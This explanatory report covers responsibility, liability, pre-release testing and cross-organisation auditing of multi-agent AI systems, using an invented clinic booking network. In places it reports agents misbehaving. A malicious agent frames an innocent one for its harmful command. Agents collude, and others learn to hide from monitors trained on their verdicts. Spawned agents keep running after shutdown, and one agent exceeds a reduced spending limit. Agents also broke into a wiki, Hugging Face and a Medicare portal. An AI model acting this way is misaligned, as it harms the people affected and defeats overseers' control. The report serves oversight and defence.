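Even a degree of 1 does not establish fault. Du and Chen describe an attack in which a malicious agent waits for an innocent agent's ordinary message, then issues a harmful command and cites that message as its reason. If the message doesn't arrive, the malicious agent behaves well. The innocent agent's message therefore passes the "but for" test, and an honest replay confirms that there would have been no harm without it.

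Audita therefore finds an agent culpable only if the agent also broke a duty registered in advance. Its report has four parts, borrowed from the law of negligence: which duties applied, which of them the agent breached, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. Separating these parts allows more detailed verdicts than naming a single culprit. For example, a scheduler that received the letter, ignored the flag and then booked an urgent slot by luck would have breached its duty without causing any harm.

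Du and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, an agent that follows the rules can't be found culpable. The proof protects agents from false accusations, but its value depends on the quality of the list of duties. For example, since Rule 1 allows extra holds, Audita would find no booking agent at fault for the appointments left empty. Du and Chen intend their reports to inform human and legal judgement, not replace it.

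### Many hands

Political theorists call it the problem of many hands when so many people contribute to a harm that nobody seems responsible for it. The degree of responsibility quantifies this problem. In the invented network, patients use 45 appointments under Rule 1 and would use 60 if all 70 paid agents held only one slot. If each agent that held back saved the same number of appointments, 61 agents would have to do so for the network to reach its threshold of 58. Each agent's degree of responsibility for missing the threshold is therefore 1/61, or less than 2%.

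But the clinics could have met the threshold by choosing Rule 2, so their own degree is 1. No one seems responsible for the harm only if the investigation stops at the agents. In a single-owner or federated setting, it's worth asking who set the rules before concluding that no one is responsible.

It is harder to trace causes and assign responsibility in open settings. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes how a person's request may pass to a coordinating agent and from there to several teams of agents. Srinivasan (2026) points out that if the coordinating agent picks helpers from different companies while it works, no human chose that combination. Harm might come from how the agents interact, with no single agent's output to blame.

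Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when harm occurs but nobody can trace it to a person who can be held responsible. In an interview with Franklin and Rachman (*Q&A*, 2026), the philosopher Christian List compares it to the gaps that corporations create. A company may cause harm even though no employee, manager or board member is individually liable. The law fills the gap by holding the company itself liable. List thinks this makes sense because some groups are agents in their own right.

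List argues that an agent must represent its environment, have goals, and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A company can meet these conditions, while a crowd moving through a square does not. The booking network is more like the crowd, because its agents serve 100 patients with competing aims. A team of agents that plans a project together, keeps shared records and corrects its own course might well qualify as an agent.

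Even if a multi-agent system qualified as a group agent, that would not settle who pays for the harm it causes. A court can take a company's assets, but List asks what the equivalent would be for an AI system. Group agency may describe some multi-agent systems well and still be a poor basis for liability, unless someone gives the system assets that a court could take. Until then, it seems better to hold the organisations that deploy the agents responsible, since they already have assets and can change how the agents behave.

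### Should agents answer to one another?

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that agents should take part in accountability themselves. They draw on research about human institutions, where a review of 217 articles on non-governmental organisations found 113 different conceptions of accountability. Most accounts still share a structure in which one party explains its conduct, and another questions the explanation and reaches a judgement that may have consequences.

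In the referral chain, the scheduler could detect that a letter describes alarming symptoms but has no flag, and query the summarising agent. The summariser might report that its input had no flag either, or that it left the flag out. The scheduler could then correct the booking and require a check on future summaries. This might take seconds, whereas the clinics' own investigation may take up to two working days.

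Cranefield and Oren expect two main benefits from having agents explain themselves. An agent that may have to explain itself has a reason to prioritise the tasks it is accountable for, and exchanging explanations can spread better ways of working. Both benefits depend on agents giving honest accounts and checking those they receive. Many explanations in the poker experiment were unreliable, and Shekkizhar and colleagues' agents never checked one another's claims. The scheduler should therefore compare the summariser's account with the log before accepting it.

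The main objection is that only people and organisations can make amends. Cranefield and Oren list four remedies from research on public services, and software can provide some of them better than others. An agent could offer redress by finding the patient an urgent slot. It could also adopt a new check to prevent a repeat, though its owner might remove the check in the next update. Any money an agent paid in compensation would belong to a person or an organisation. A sanction on an agent, such as giving its work to a competitor, harms its owner, and it's doubtful that the agent itself loses anything.

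The objection seems right about compensation and sanctions, and also about apology, which means little from a party that can't lose anything. It doesn't defeat the proposal, since Cranefield and Oren deliberately set aside the accountability of the people who build and deploy AI. Agents that question one another could make failures rarer and repairs faster. The clinics would still need a named organisation responsible for every agent, to pay for any harm and make sure promised changes last.

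### What the law says about liability

Courts can hold someone liable for what software does without deciding whether the software itself can be responsible. PYMNTS reports that courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as a legal actor, and will instead ask whether the company or person that deployed the agent authorised what it did. In a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, a US court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers who used it. Workday could therefore be directly liable alongside the employers.

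Lawyers disagree about how much autonomous agents change legal responsibility. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* overstates the difficulty when it says that tort law, which covers civil wrongs, traditionally requires a clear causal link between human intent and a harmful outcome. Negligence depends on whether someone took reasonable care, and people are often liable for results they never intended. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses the term "technological exceptionalism" for the belief that AI defeats ordinary ideas of causation. A Stanford white paper, which Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) discuss in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, argues that an agent's autonomy should not by itself create a responsibility gap.

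This second view is more convincing for a single agent with a known owner. A company that deploys an agent knowing it will act unpredictably can reasonably bear the risk. The problem Srinivasan raises is more specific to multi-agent systems. Existing rules assume that a person authorised a particular AI system and that someone can identify its developer. The component parts doctrine in product liability also assumes that the parts are static. When agents from three companies combine for a single task, it may be unclear what the finished product was or who made it.

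The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must implement by 9 December 2026, offers part of an answer. It classes software and AI as products and imposes strict liability for defects, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes that how courts will apply such rules to particular failures by AI agents is still unsettled. Under the directive, when several businesses are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them. A patient would then not have to work out which of five agents lost her flag, but she would still have to show that a product was defective and that the defect harmed her.

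A patient whose illness worsened after a lost flag might therefore have a claim. A patient whose free agent found no slot under Rule 1 probably would not, because the directive covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, but not an unequal chance of an appointment. Every agent may also have worked as its maker intended. Product liability protects people from defective agents much better than from unfair arrangements between agents that work.

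Responsibility also depends on who had control. The policy institute interface reports that British law on automated vehicles holds the manufacturer or software developer, not the person inside, responsible for offences that result from the way the vehicle drives itself. The institute proposes grading AI agents by autonomy so that courts and insurers can apply similar reasoning. Users can still share responsibility. Lawfare argues that if a doctor knows a tool's error rate and uses it anyway, it would make little sense to hold only the developer accountable. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the companies that build the underlying models.

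The clinics can close some of these gaps by contract. They could agree to first rebook anyone whose flag went missing and pay any compensation due, then recover the cost from whichever supplier was at fault. Patients would not have to wait for the investigation or understand its result. The clinics would also have a strong reason to keep good logs, because without evidence of the cause they would bear the whole cost. The contract should set out how the clinics and suppliers will split the cost when either of two faults alone would have caused the harm, or when nobody can find the cause, since neither a replay nor a degree of responsibility can settle the split.

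## How to test the whole system before release

A contract can settle who pays for a lost flag, but the patient would be better off if the clinics had found the fault before she relied on the network. To find it, they have to test the agents together, because in the invented example the network fails under Rule 1 even though every agent serves its own user well. Madigan and colleagues' results also suggest that discussion can change a model's bias.

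### Four stages

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, set out a sequence of tests for the Australian government, a year before their report on the three settings. Each stage exposes people to a little more risk than the one before:

1. In simulation, the agents act in a simplified virtual environment.
2. In a sandbox, they work under realistic constraints but cannot affect anything outside it.
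3. In a pilot, they serve a small number of real people, with extra controls and closer human supervision.
4. In full deployment, people monitor the system for known failures and look for new ones.

Testers analyse results throughout all four stages. If results from two stages conflict, the testers should find out why before they move on. For example, if simulated patients use 60 appointments a week but the sandbox fills only 52, the clinics should not start a pilot hoping that the true figure is somewhere in between.

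A pilot can also look better than full deployment will, because the extra supervisors may quietly fix coordination problems. To check for this, the clinics could run the last few weeks of the pilot with only the staff they plan to keep. The supervisors need testing too. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues suggest slipping known errors into the work that people review and counting how many they catch under a normal workload.

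### Six failures to look for

The 2025 report describes six ways a group of agents can fail. The table pairs each with a test the clinics could run.

| Failure | What happens | A possible test (invented example) |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent's mistake passes down the chain and grows | Change one date in a referral and see how far the error travels |
| Communication failure | Agents interpret the same message differently | Write "soon" or "priority" instead of "urgent" |
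| Monoculture collapse | Agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs | Give all five referral agents the same unusual letters and compare their errors |
| Conformity bias | Agents adopt and reinforce each other's mistakes | Have one agent insist that an urgent case is routine |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent misjudges what others know or will do | Ask each agent to predict the next agent's action, then compare |
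| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue their own targets and the overall result is bad | Let paid agents hold several slots and count the empty appointments |

Testers can easily miss the last failure if they look only at each agent's target. Reid and colleagues imagine a retailer with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that conserves cash. The second agent holds every order above $10,000 for approval, so the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents meet their targets, but the retailer loses its bulk discounts.

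The list assumes that one organisation controls every agent, which isn't true of the clinics. Their tests also need to cover failures between organisations, such as collusion.

### Does the test measure what it claims to measure?

The central concern of the 2025 report is validity, which means that a test measures what it is supposed to measure and supports the conclusions people draw from it. The report distinguishes five kinds:

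- Content validity: the test covers the relevant cases. A set of neatly typed referral letters would leave out scanned and handwritten ones.
- Criterion validity: the results agree with a trusted standard or with real outcomes, such as the clinics' attendance records.
- Construct validity: the measure captures the thing of interest. Confirmed bookings are a poor measure of benefit if many patients don't turn up.
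- External validity: the results hold outside the test environment.
- Consequential validity: the testers have considered what happens if people rely on the test and it is wrong.

An experiment with customer-service agents shows how badly construct validity can fail. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in an existing benchmark, which passes an agent if the final database matches the expected one. The participants judged 71% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. They weren't always right, since a customer may be pleased with an agent that broke company policy. Later audits also found faults in the benchmark. But a clinic that looked only at the automatic score would learn little about what patients thought of the service.

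Language models that grade other agents need checking as well. Reid and colleagues recommend comparing the models' verdicts with human verdicts on a representative sample, and repeating the comparison whenever the system or the grading model changes.

### Designing the simulation

A simulation should include the agents exactly as the clinics will deploy them, the channels they use to interact, and the controls that limit them. It must also run long enough for the agents to react to one another, because a short test can miss strategies that develop slowly.

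The clinics can then vary the conditions.

| Condition | Settings to try (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Mix of agents | All built on one model, or on several |
| Share of patients with free agents | 10%, 30% or 50% |
| Counterparties | Cooperative agents, careless agents, or agents that try to get round the limit on holds |
| Load | 80, 100 or 150 patients for the 64 slots |

The share of weak agents in a test matters because a weak agent may do badly only when it meets a strong one. In Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, two of the four parallel runs used only the stronger model and two mixed it with a weaker one. The average price was $18.63 when both sides had the stronger model and $24.18 when a stronger seller faced a weaker buyer. Testing with only the stronger model would have missed this difference.

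The table gives 54 combinations, which may be too many to test thoroughly with 100 agents in each. The clinics could change one condition at a time, then combine the settings that did the most damage. They should repeat any test that gives a surprising result, because 54 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level would produce two or three false alarms even if nothing had changed.

Testers should also introduce faults on purpose. The 2026 report suggests making agents unavailable, delaying replies, corrupting messages and having tools return contradictory results, then measuring whether the system contains the fault or amplifies it. This reveals rare problems much faster than waiting for them to arise in normal operation. The testers should either be independent of the developers, who have deadlines to meet, or be rewarded for finding real faults.

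None of these results means much without something to compare them with. The clinics need at least three baselines:

- One agent doing the whole job. In the invented referral chain, five handoffs at 99% lose 4.9% of urgent flags. A single agent that missed 2% would do better.
- A simple rule in ordinary code, such as a lottery that fills the slots without any booking agents.
- The existing human process, such as receptionists who book by telephone.

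Comparing agents with simple rules can show how much the agents add, as in Bansal and colleagues' restaurant market. With ordinary keyword search, the stronger models did better than a program that chose at random among restaurants serving the right dishes, and better than one that chose the cheapest of these. They did not beat a program that chose at random among restaurants with both the right dishes and the right amenities, such as parking. Giving the random program information about amenities therefore helped at least as much as replacing it with a stronger model.

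### How many simulated weeks?

Suppose the clinics want to know whether a new version of the network would reduce free-agent patients' chance of an appointment from 60% to 50%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If every patient's outcome were independent, the number of patients needed for each version would be:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385

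With 30 free-agent patients a week, that is about 13 weeks of each version. But patients in the same week compete for the same slots, so their outcomes are not independent. The clinics should treat each simulated week as one observation, record the share of free-agent patients who used an appointment, and see how much that share varies from week to week:

weeks per version = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference to detect)²

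The dependence between patients' outcomes can make the weekly share either more or less variable. In a fair lottery for 60 slots, one patient's success slightly lowers everyone else's chances. This keeps the weekly share fairly steady, with a standard deviation of about 7.5 percentage points, and 9 weeks of each version would be enough. But if a consultant falls ill, many patients lose out together. If such events raised the standard deviation to 14 points, the clinics would need 31 weeks of each version. They can measure the actual standard deviation in a short trial run, and should add a week or two because the formula slightly underestimates the weeks needed when samples are small.

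If the agents remember earlier weeks, even a week is too small a unit. A strategy an agent learns in week 2 will affect every later week, so the clinics would have to restart the whole simulation many times and count each run as one observation.

Published experiments often use few runs. For example, Bansal and colleagues ran each of theirs five times. With five runs of each version, a tester has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about twice the standard deviation between runs. Five runs were probably enough to detect the large welfare losses that Bansal and colleagues found, but too few to reliably detect many smaller ones.

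Rare failures need a different calculation. If a referral chain lost one flag in every 1,000 referrals, the chance of seeing no loss in 3,000 independent runs would be:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

If the system completes 3,000 runs without a failure, the testers can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. To allow one failure and still make this claim, they need about 4,750 runs, and they must decide whether to allow it before they start. They also need varied letters. Running the same 50 letters 60 times each gives 3,000 results, but the testers learn little about how the system would handle a 51st letter with unusual wording.

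The claim also applies only to the simulated conditions. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor, which should be larger when the simulation is less realistic. With a factor of 5, a limit of 1 in 1,000 becomes 1 in 200. At 20 urgent referrals a week, the clinics should plan for as many as five lost flags a year instead of one. Reid and colleagues don't say how to choose the factor, so it mostly makes the testers' doubts explicit.

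### Simulated people are too easy to serve

Many tests use language models to simulate users. In September 2025, *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* described direct comparisons between simulated and real users as scarce, and the results published since then are not encouraging.

Zhou and colleagues tested 31 customer simulators on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks that their human participants attempted. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulators. The simulators volunteered more information than people did, and were more polite and less likely to complain. When GPT-4o was the simulator, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. When the researchers told a simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, its overall realism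 score fell.

The problem extends beyond customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the behaviour of real users and that of 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks.

For the clinics' justice threshold, it matters even more that simulators represent some people worse than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 shopping tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o. The agent succeeded in 51% of attempts by Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39% of attempts by those who spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52% and 33%, although this age group included only 22 AAVE speakers. The simulated users' results also matched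 those of AAVE speakers less closely, with an average error of 20 points, compared with 12 for Standard American English speakers.

Average scores can hide such errors. The researchers had picked tasks on which the agent's success rate with simulated users averaged 50%, and its success rate with all the American participants was similar, at 45%. But on tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with people. Some of this second difference is probably luck, because the agent had only five attempts at each task with simulated users and might have succeeded on a sixth.

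Simulators are still useful for comparing many versions cheaply. Zhou and colleagues recommend using them for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the conclusions. But if the clinics tested only 50 people from each of two groups, with one attempt each, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 28 percentage points or more. That would be enough to reveal a simulator that was badly wrong about one group, but not a gap near the 5-point threshold.

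### Strangers and people who adapt

Booking agents from other companies pose a similar problem, because the clinics can't copy them into their simulation. In a federated setting, the agreement can require every company to bring its agent to a shared sandbox. The 2026 report recommends this kind of joint testing. Where it isn't possible, an organisation can build a range of plausible counterparties, but the results then depend on its guesses. Copies of its own agent are a particularly weak substitute. They may cooperate well only because they share habits, as the learning agents Stastny and colleagues trained together did.

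In an open setting, where any counterparty may be hostile, testers can play the hostile agent themselves. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) took this approach with agents that had their own email accounts, persistent storage and a private chat server shared with people and other agents. The failures included agents getting stuck in loops and passing libellous claims to one another. One example proves that a weakness exists, but this kind of test can't show how common it is.

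A test before release also cannot show how people will change their behaviour once they understand the system. Under Rule 2, some patients may learn to enter the lottery twice by registering with two booking companies. The clinics can ask testers to look for such tricks, but thousands of patients with a reason to look will probably find more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that multi-agent failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory, and calls for field tests alongside theory and simulation.

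### When to stop a pilot

The clinics should write down the stopping conditions before the pilot begins, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. The pilot should stop at once if, for example, an agent obtains a second hold that the protocol should have refused, a patient comes to serious harm, or the logs are too incomplete to trace a lost flag.

Other conditions have to allow for chance, because even a fair lottery often exceeds the 5-point limit on the gap between groups in a single week. The clinics could stop the pilot if the average gap over four weeks exceeded 16 points, counting the gap as negative in weeks that favoured free-agent patients. A fair lottery would exceed this limit in about 0.3% of four-week periods, while a network with Rule 1's gap of 31 points almost always would. Smaller gaps take longer to detect, which is a good reason to run the pilot for at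 least 18 weeks. For beneficence, the clinics could stop if patients used fewer than 58 appointments on average over four weeks, once they had checked in the simulation how often this would happen by chance.

The pilot would handle 360 urgent referrals in 18 weeks. If the chain met its target of keeping 99.9% of flags, the chance of losing two or more would be about 5%. One lost flag should therefore prompt an investigation, with a replay of the run if possible, and a second should stop the pilot. Even if no flags were lost, the result would show only that the chain loses fewer than about 1 flag in 120, so the pilot is far too small to confirm the target. It can still reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate.

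Someone must also be able to stop the agents. The 2026 report warns that agents started by another agent may keep running after that agent shuts down, so the stop command has to reach them too. At the clinics, a named manager should have the authority to give that command, and receptionists should be ready to take over the bookings and honour those already made.

### When to test again

A test result applies to the version the clinics tested. Reid and colleagues point out that rewording an agent's instructions or giving it a new tool effectively creates a different agent. The amount of retesting can depend on the change.

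| Change (invented example) | Minimum retest |
|---|---|
| New model, instructions or tool for one agent | That agent's own tests, then the whole chain in the sandbox |
| A new booking company joins | A joint sandbox test with its agent |
| Demand or the share of free agents moves outside the tested range | New simulations at the new level |
| A new booking rule | All the stages, starting with simulation |
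| A failure that the tests did not predict | The old tests plus new ones based on the failure |

The agreement between the clinics and the companies should require notice of every such change. This may not be enough, because a booking company might rent its model from another firm that updates it without saying so. The clinics could send the same small set of artificial referrals through the chain every day and order a retest if the results shift more than usual.

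The clinics can't repeat an 18-week pilot for every update. As a practical compromise, they can keep the old version running until the new one passes in the sandbox, then move a tenth of referrals to the new version under the same stopping conditions. This works only if the old version remains available, and they also need it for replays.

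## How to audit agents in use and across organisations

Testing before release shows how agents are likely to behave. Once patients depend on the network, an auditor has to use several organisations' records to establish how it has behaved, and some of those organisations may prefer not to share theirs.

### The completed audit sheet

The audit of the invented clinic network covers 18 weeks for each booking rule and applies the thresholds already set.

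| Criterion (invented figures) | Threshold | Evidence | Owner | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beneficence: appointments used each week, of 64 | At least 58 | Attendance records | The clinics | 45, fail | 60, pass | 62, pass |
| Justice: gap between paid-agent and free-agent patients | At most 5 points | Attendance records, matched to type of agent | The clinics | 31.0, fail | 0, pass | 31.4, fail |
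| Explicability: time taken to find where an urgent referral lost its flag | Two working days, for every lost referral | Flags sent and received, and handoff logs | The clinics, with logs from each operator | Pass with full logs | Pass with full logs | Pass with full logs |
| Verdict | All three | | | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Rule 2 passes the first criterion by only two appointments a week, so the auditor should check that the attendance records are accurate. If more than 1 in 30 of the recorded visits never took place, the true average would be below 58. The auditor could contact a random sample of 90 patients recorded as attending. If all 90 confirm that they came, the auditor can rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence. A sample of 20 would rule out only error rates above about 14%.

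The third criterion doesn't depend on the booking rule. Suppose the referral chain lost 18 urgent flags in 18 weeks, six of them on referrals to each clinic, and each clinic keeps the logs for the last two of the five handoffs. With every log available, investigators located all 18 losses within two working days, so the network passed. The auditor should still report the 18 losses alongside the pass, because the criterion measures how fast the clinics find a loss, not how many occur.

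Suppose one clinic withholds its logs. The other organisations' logs show that four of its six flags disappeared in the first three handoffs. The other two survived the third handoff but were missing when the clinic booked the patients, and nobody outside the clinic can tell at which of the last two handoffs they disappeared. Investigators have located 16 of the 18 losses, or 89%. The threshold applies to every lost referral, so the network fails, even under Rule 2.

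The figures look better if the clinic withholds more. If it also refuses to say which flags arrived, the two losses inside the clinic are missing from the records, which then show 16 lost flags, all traced. A careless auditor would report a score of 100%. Under Ahn's rule for missing data, the result is "undetermined" and the network has not passed. The auditor could also ask the family doctors which of their urgent patients got an urgent appointment, because that check doesn't rely on the clinic.

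### What an auditor can demand in each setting

An auditor without legal powers can demand only what the organisations involved have the authority to hand over. The table shows how the clinic audit works in each of the three settings.

| Setting (invented example) | What the auditor can demand | Appointments used | Gap between groups | Tracing a lost flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-owner: one hospital group runs every agent | Full records | Can check | Can check | Can check |
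| Federated: clinics and agent companies share an agreement | The access written into the contract | Can check | Only if companies must report each patient's type of agent | Only if every operator must supply its logs |
| Open: patients send any agent they like | The clinics' own records, and whatever others choose to reveal | Can check | Can only estimate, for example by asking patients | Only as far as the edge of the clinics' own systems |

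Full records don't guarantee that anyone understands them. Reid and colleagues suggest picking completed tasks and asking the agents' supervisors to reconstruct what happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have stepped in. The auditor can then measure how accurate the reconstructions are and how long they take. The auditor can also check how quickly supervisors approve requests, since someone who approves 200 an hour spends at most 18 seconds on each on average.

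Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* that such supervision is real only if the responsible person has the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. They add that a supervisor may see only the final output, while another organisation holds the log of the step that mattered.

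This is the main difficulty in a federated setting. Reid and colleagues call the result a broken attribution chain, in which each organisation has logged its own agents but nobody can join the logs. They propose a shared identity system that links each agent to its principal, a shared log that reveals any tampering, and a signature from each organisation on the record of its own agents' actions, which commits the organisation to that account. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, ask for one log entry per handoff, which would mean five entries per referral for the clinics.

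Logs can match word for word even when the agents have misunderstood each other. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 bags of coffee for delivery on "03-07-2026", meaning 7 March. A supplier's agent could read the same entry as 3 July. The agreement therefore has to define the fields as well as require them.

The auditor also needs to know which permissions were in force when an agent acted. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent with authority to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiation, its principal cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent, which checked its authority only at the start, closes a deal above the new limit. An auditor who saw only the original permission would find nothing wrong. The clinics would have the same problem if they banned multiple holds on a Wednesday and some agents had last read the rules on Monday.

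Access granted by contract also has to protect patients' privacy. Jenkins and colleagues propose judging a logging system by whether each party can answer the questions it is entitled to ask without seeing irrelevant personal data. The auditor of the booking rule needs to know what type of agent each patient has and whether the patient attended, but not the reason for the appointment.

In an open setting, testing an unknown party's agent tells an auditor very little, because a test can reveal an ability but can't rule out one that the agent's owner has reason to hide. The auditor should mainly check what the organisation's own agent may commit to, which outside claims it accepts without checking, and how much damage a hostile counterparty could do. For the clinics, this means checking that their booking system refuses a second hold regardless of who requests it.

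### Identifiers, monitoring and automatic stops

Auditors will need tools that no single organisation can supply. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo*, from September 2026, presents five areas for action from a workshop with the Brookings Institution, a US think tank: identifying agents, evaluating how they interact, monitoring them (including automatic containment), reporting incidents, and using incentives such as liability, insurance and procurement standards. Who should carry out each action is less settled, and the foundation lists the question of which actors are best placed to do so as a topic for a follow-up seminar.

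An agent identifier lets an auditor connect an action to a principal. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a design, from a workshop of 25 people, that works much like a car's licence plate. The principal registers the agent with a third party, which issues a pseudonymous identifier. Other agents see only the identifier, but the third party can trace it to a legal person if something goes wrong. A separate profile can list what the agent may do and which models it uses. From these profiles, the clinics' auditor could see at once whether all five referral agents rely on the same model.

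Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but in an open setting nobody can compel someone who runs an agent on a home computer to register it. Software is also easy to copy. Hadfield and colleagues note that agents can split, merge or exist for 20 milliseconds, so the identifier has to show which copy acted and where that copy came from.

Another problem is that one person can have many agents. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Under Rule 2, a patient who entered the lottery under two names would raise their chance of an appointment from 60% to more than 80%. The registry could prevent this by giving each person one root credential, but it would have to check everyone's identity.

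The design's privacy protection makes duplicates harder to spot. Its identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that an agent has a different one for each organisation it deals with. If three clinics compared their lists, they would not see that three identifiers belonged to the same patient. To catch duplicates, the clinics would have to register as a single organisation or ask the registry to look for them.

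Shared monitoring can reveal patterns that no participant sees alone. If a patient's agent holds one slot at each of the three clinics, each clinic sees one hold and no violation, although the patient has three. For markets, Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring for prices that move together and bids that reinforce one another. They want the shared agreement to make this monitoring compulsory, because companies profit when their agents collude and so have little reason to look for it.

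The weakness of shared monitoring is the number of false alarms. The 70 paid agents in the clinic network form 2,415 pairs. A monitor that flagged 1% of innocent pairs for acting in step would raise about 24 false alarms a week, and the staff might soon start to ignore them. Monitoring can also become less reliable if developers use a monitor's verdicts to train the agents, because the agents may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. Reid and colleagues therefore advise keeping those verdicts out of training.

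An automatic stop, or circuit breaker, pauses agents when a measure crosses a limit. This is useful because agents can do a lot of damage before a person reads an alert. But stopping also does harm, since a booking system that shuts down leaves patients without appointments. A rival company might also trigger the stop deliberately, for example by registering false duplicates of another company's patients.

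The clinics could reduce both risks by stopping the agents in stages. The system would first refuse the suspicious booking, then suspend one company's agents, and hand everything to receptionists only as a last resort. Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period, a delay before a transaction becomes final. An hour's delay would give the clinics time to cancel a wrongly allocated slot, but it could waste an appointment that came free at short notice.

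### Incident reports

Organisations can learn from incident reports about failures they may share. If an update makes one clinic's agent drop flags, the other two clinics want to know before they install it. Reid and colleagues find that incident data remain scarce. Public databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, record harms only after they become public. Companies have reputational reasons not to disclose the smaller failures they find internally, though reports of these would often be the most useful to others.

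Two cases from 2026 show that voluntary reporting is unreliable. Nolan (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki and that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had broken the story, though unnamed employees said they had known for weeks. OpenAI software also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was contained. A duty to report known incidents would have helped with the wiki, but it could not have produced an early warning about Hugging Face.

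Accounts of the Hugging Face case differ on how many agents took part. iTnews and the law firm Sparke Helmore describe one agent, while Nolan and Hadfield and colleagues refer to several. Anyone studying how agents fail together needs this basic fact, so an incident form should record the number of agents, who deployed each one, and what passed between them.

Hadfield and colleagues propose a regular supplement called a model deployment card, in which an AI company would report, perhaps every quarter, how its models behave in use. The card could cover attempts by agents to escape or collude. Regular figures are harder to leave out than single embarrassing incidents. But each company would report on itself, and a pattern that arises between two companies' agents might not appear on either card.

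### The Medicare breach as a test of notification

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. News reports describe a single agent, so the case provides little evidence about how agents interact, but it is a good test of notification because the dates are public.

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the sequence of events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament.

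| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
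| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learn of it | 92 |

If the law had required OpenAI to notify the agency within 72 hours of discovery, the email would have arrived by 15 August, at least 26 days sooner. But this duty would not have shortened the period of up to 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A deadline that runs from discovery can even give a company a reason not to look. The clinics avoid this by starting their two-day deadline when a referral arrives without its flag. A law could do something similar by also requiring companies to search their agents' logs within a set time.

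OpenAI wrote to an address meant for security tips from the public, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone at the agency read the email. Senior officials elsewhere in government learned of it a week later. A notification duty should therefore also name the person who receives the report and require a reply. In the clinics' agreement, each report should give the dates of the failure and its discovery, so that an auditor can calculate how long the failure took to discover and then to report.

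In December 2025, iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reported that the agency had no legal authority to compel other organisations to share details of breaches involving credentials it had issued. The federal auditor recommended giving it this power for incidents involving Medicare or Centrelink identifiers. Even this power might not have covered this case, because OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agent accessed personal information or credentials.

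The Australian government has also promised to make AI breach reporting compulsory and set up a regulator, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans "significant penalties". The legislation is due in 2027.

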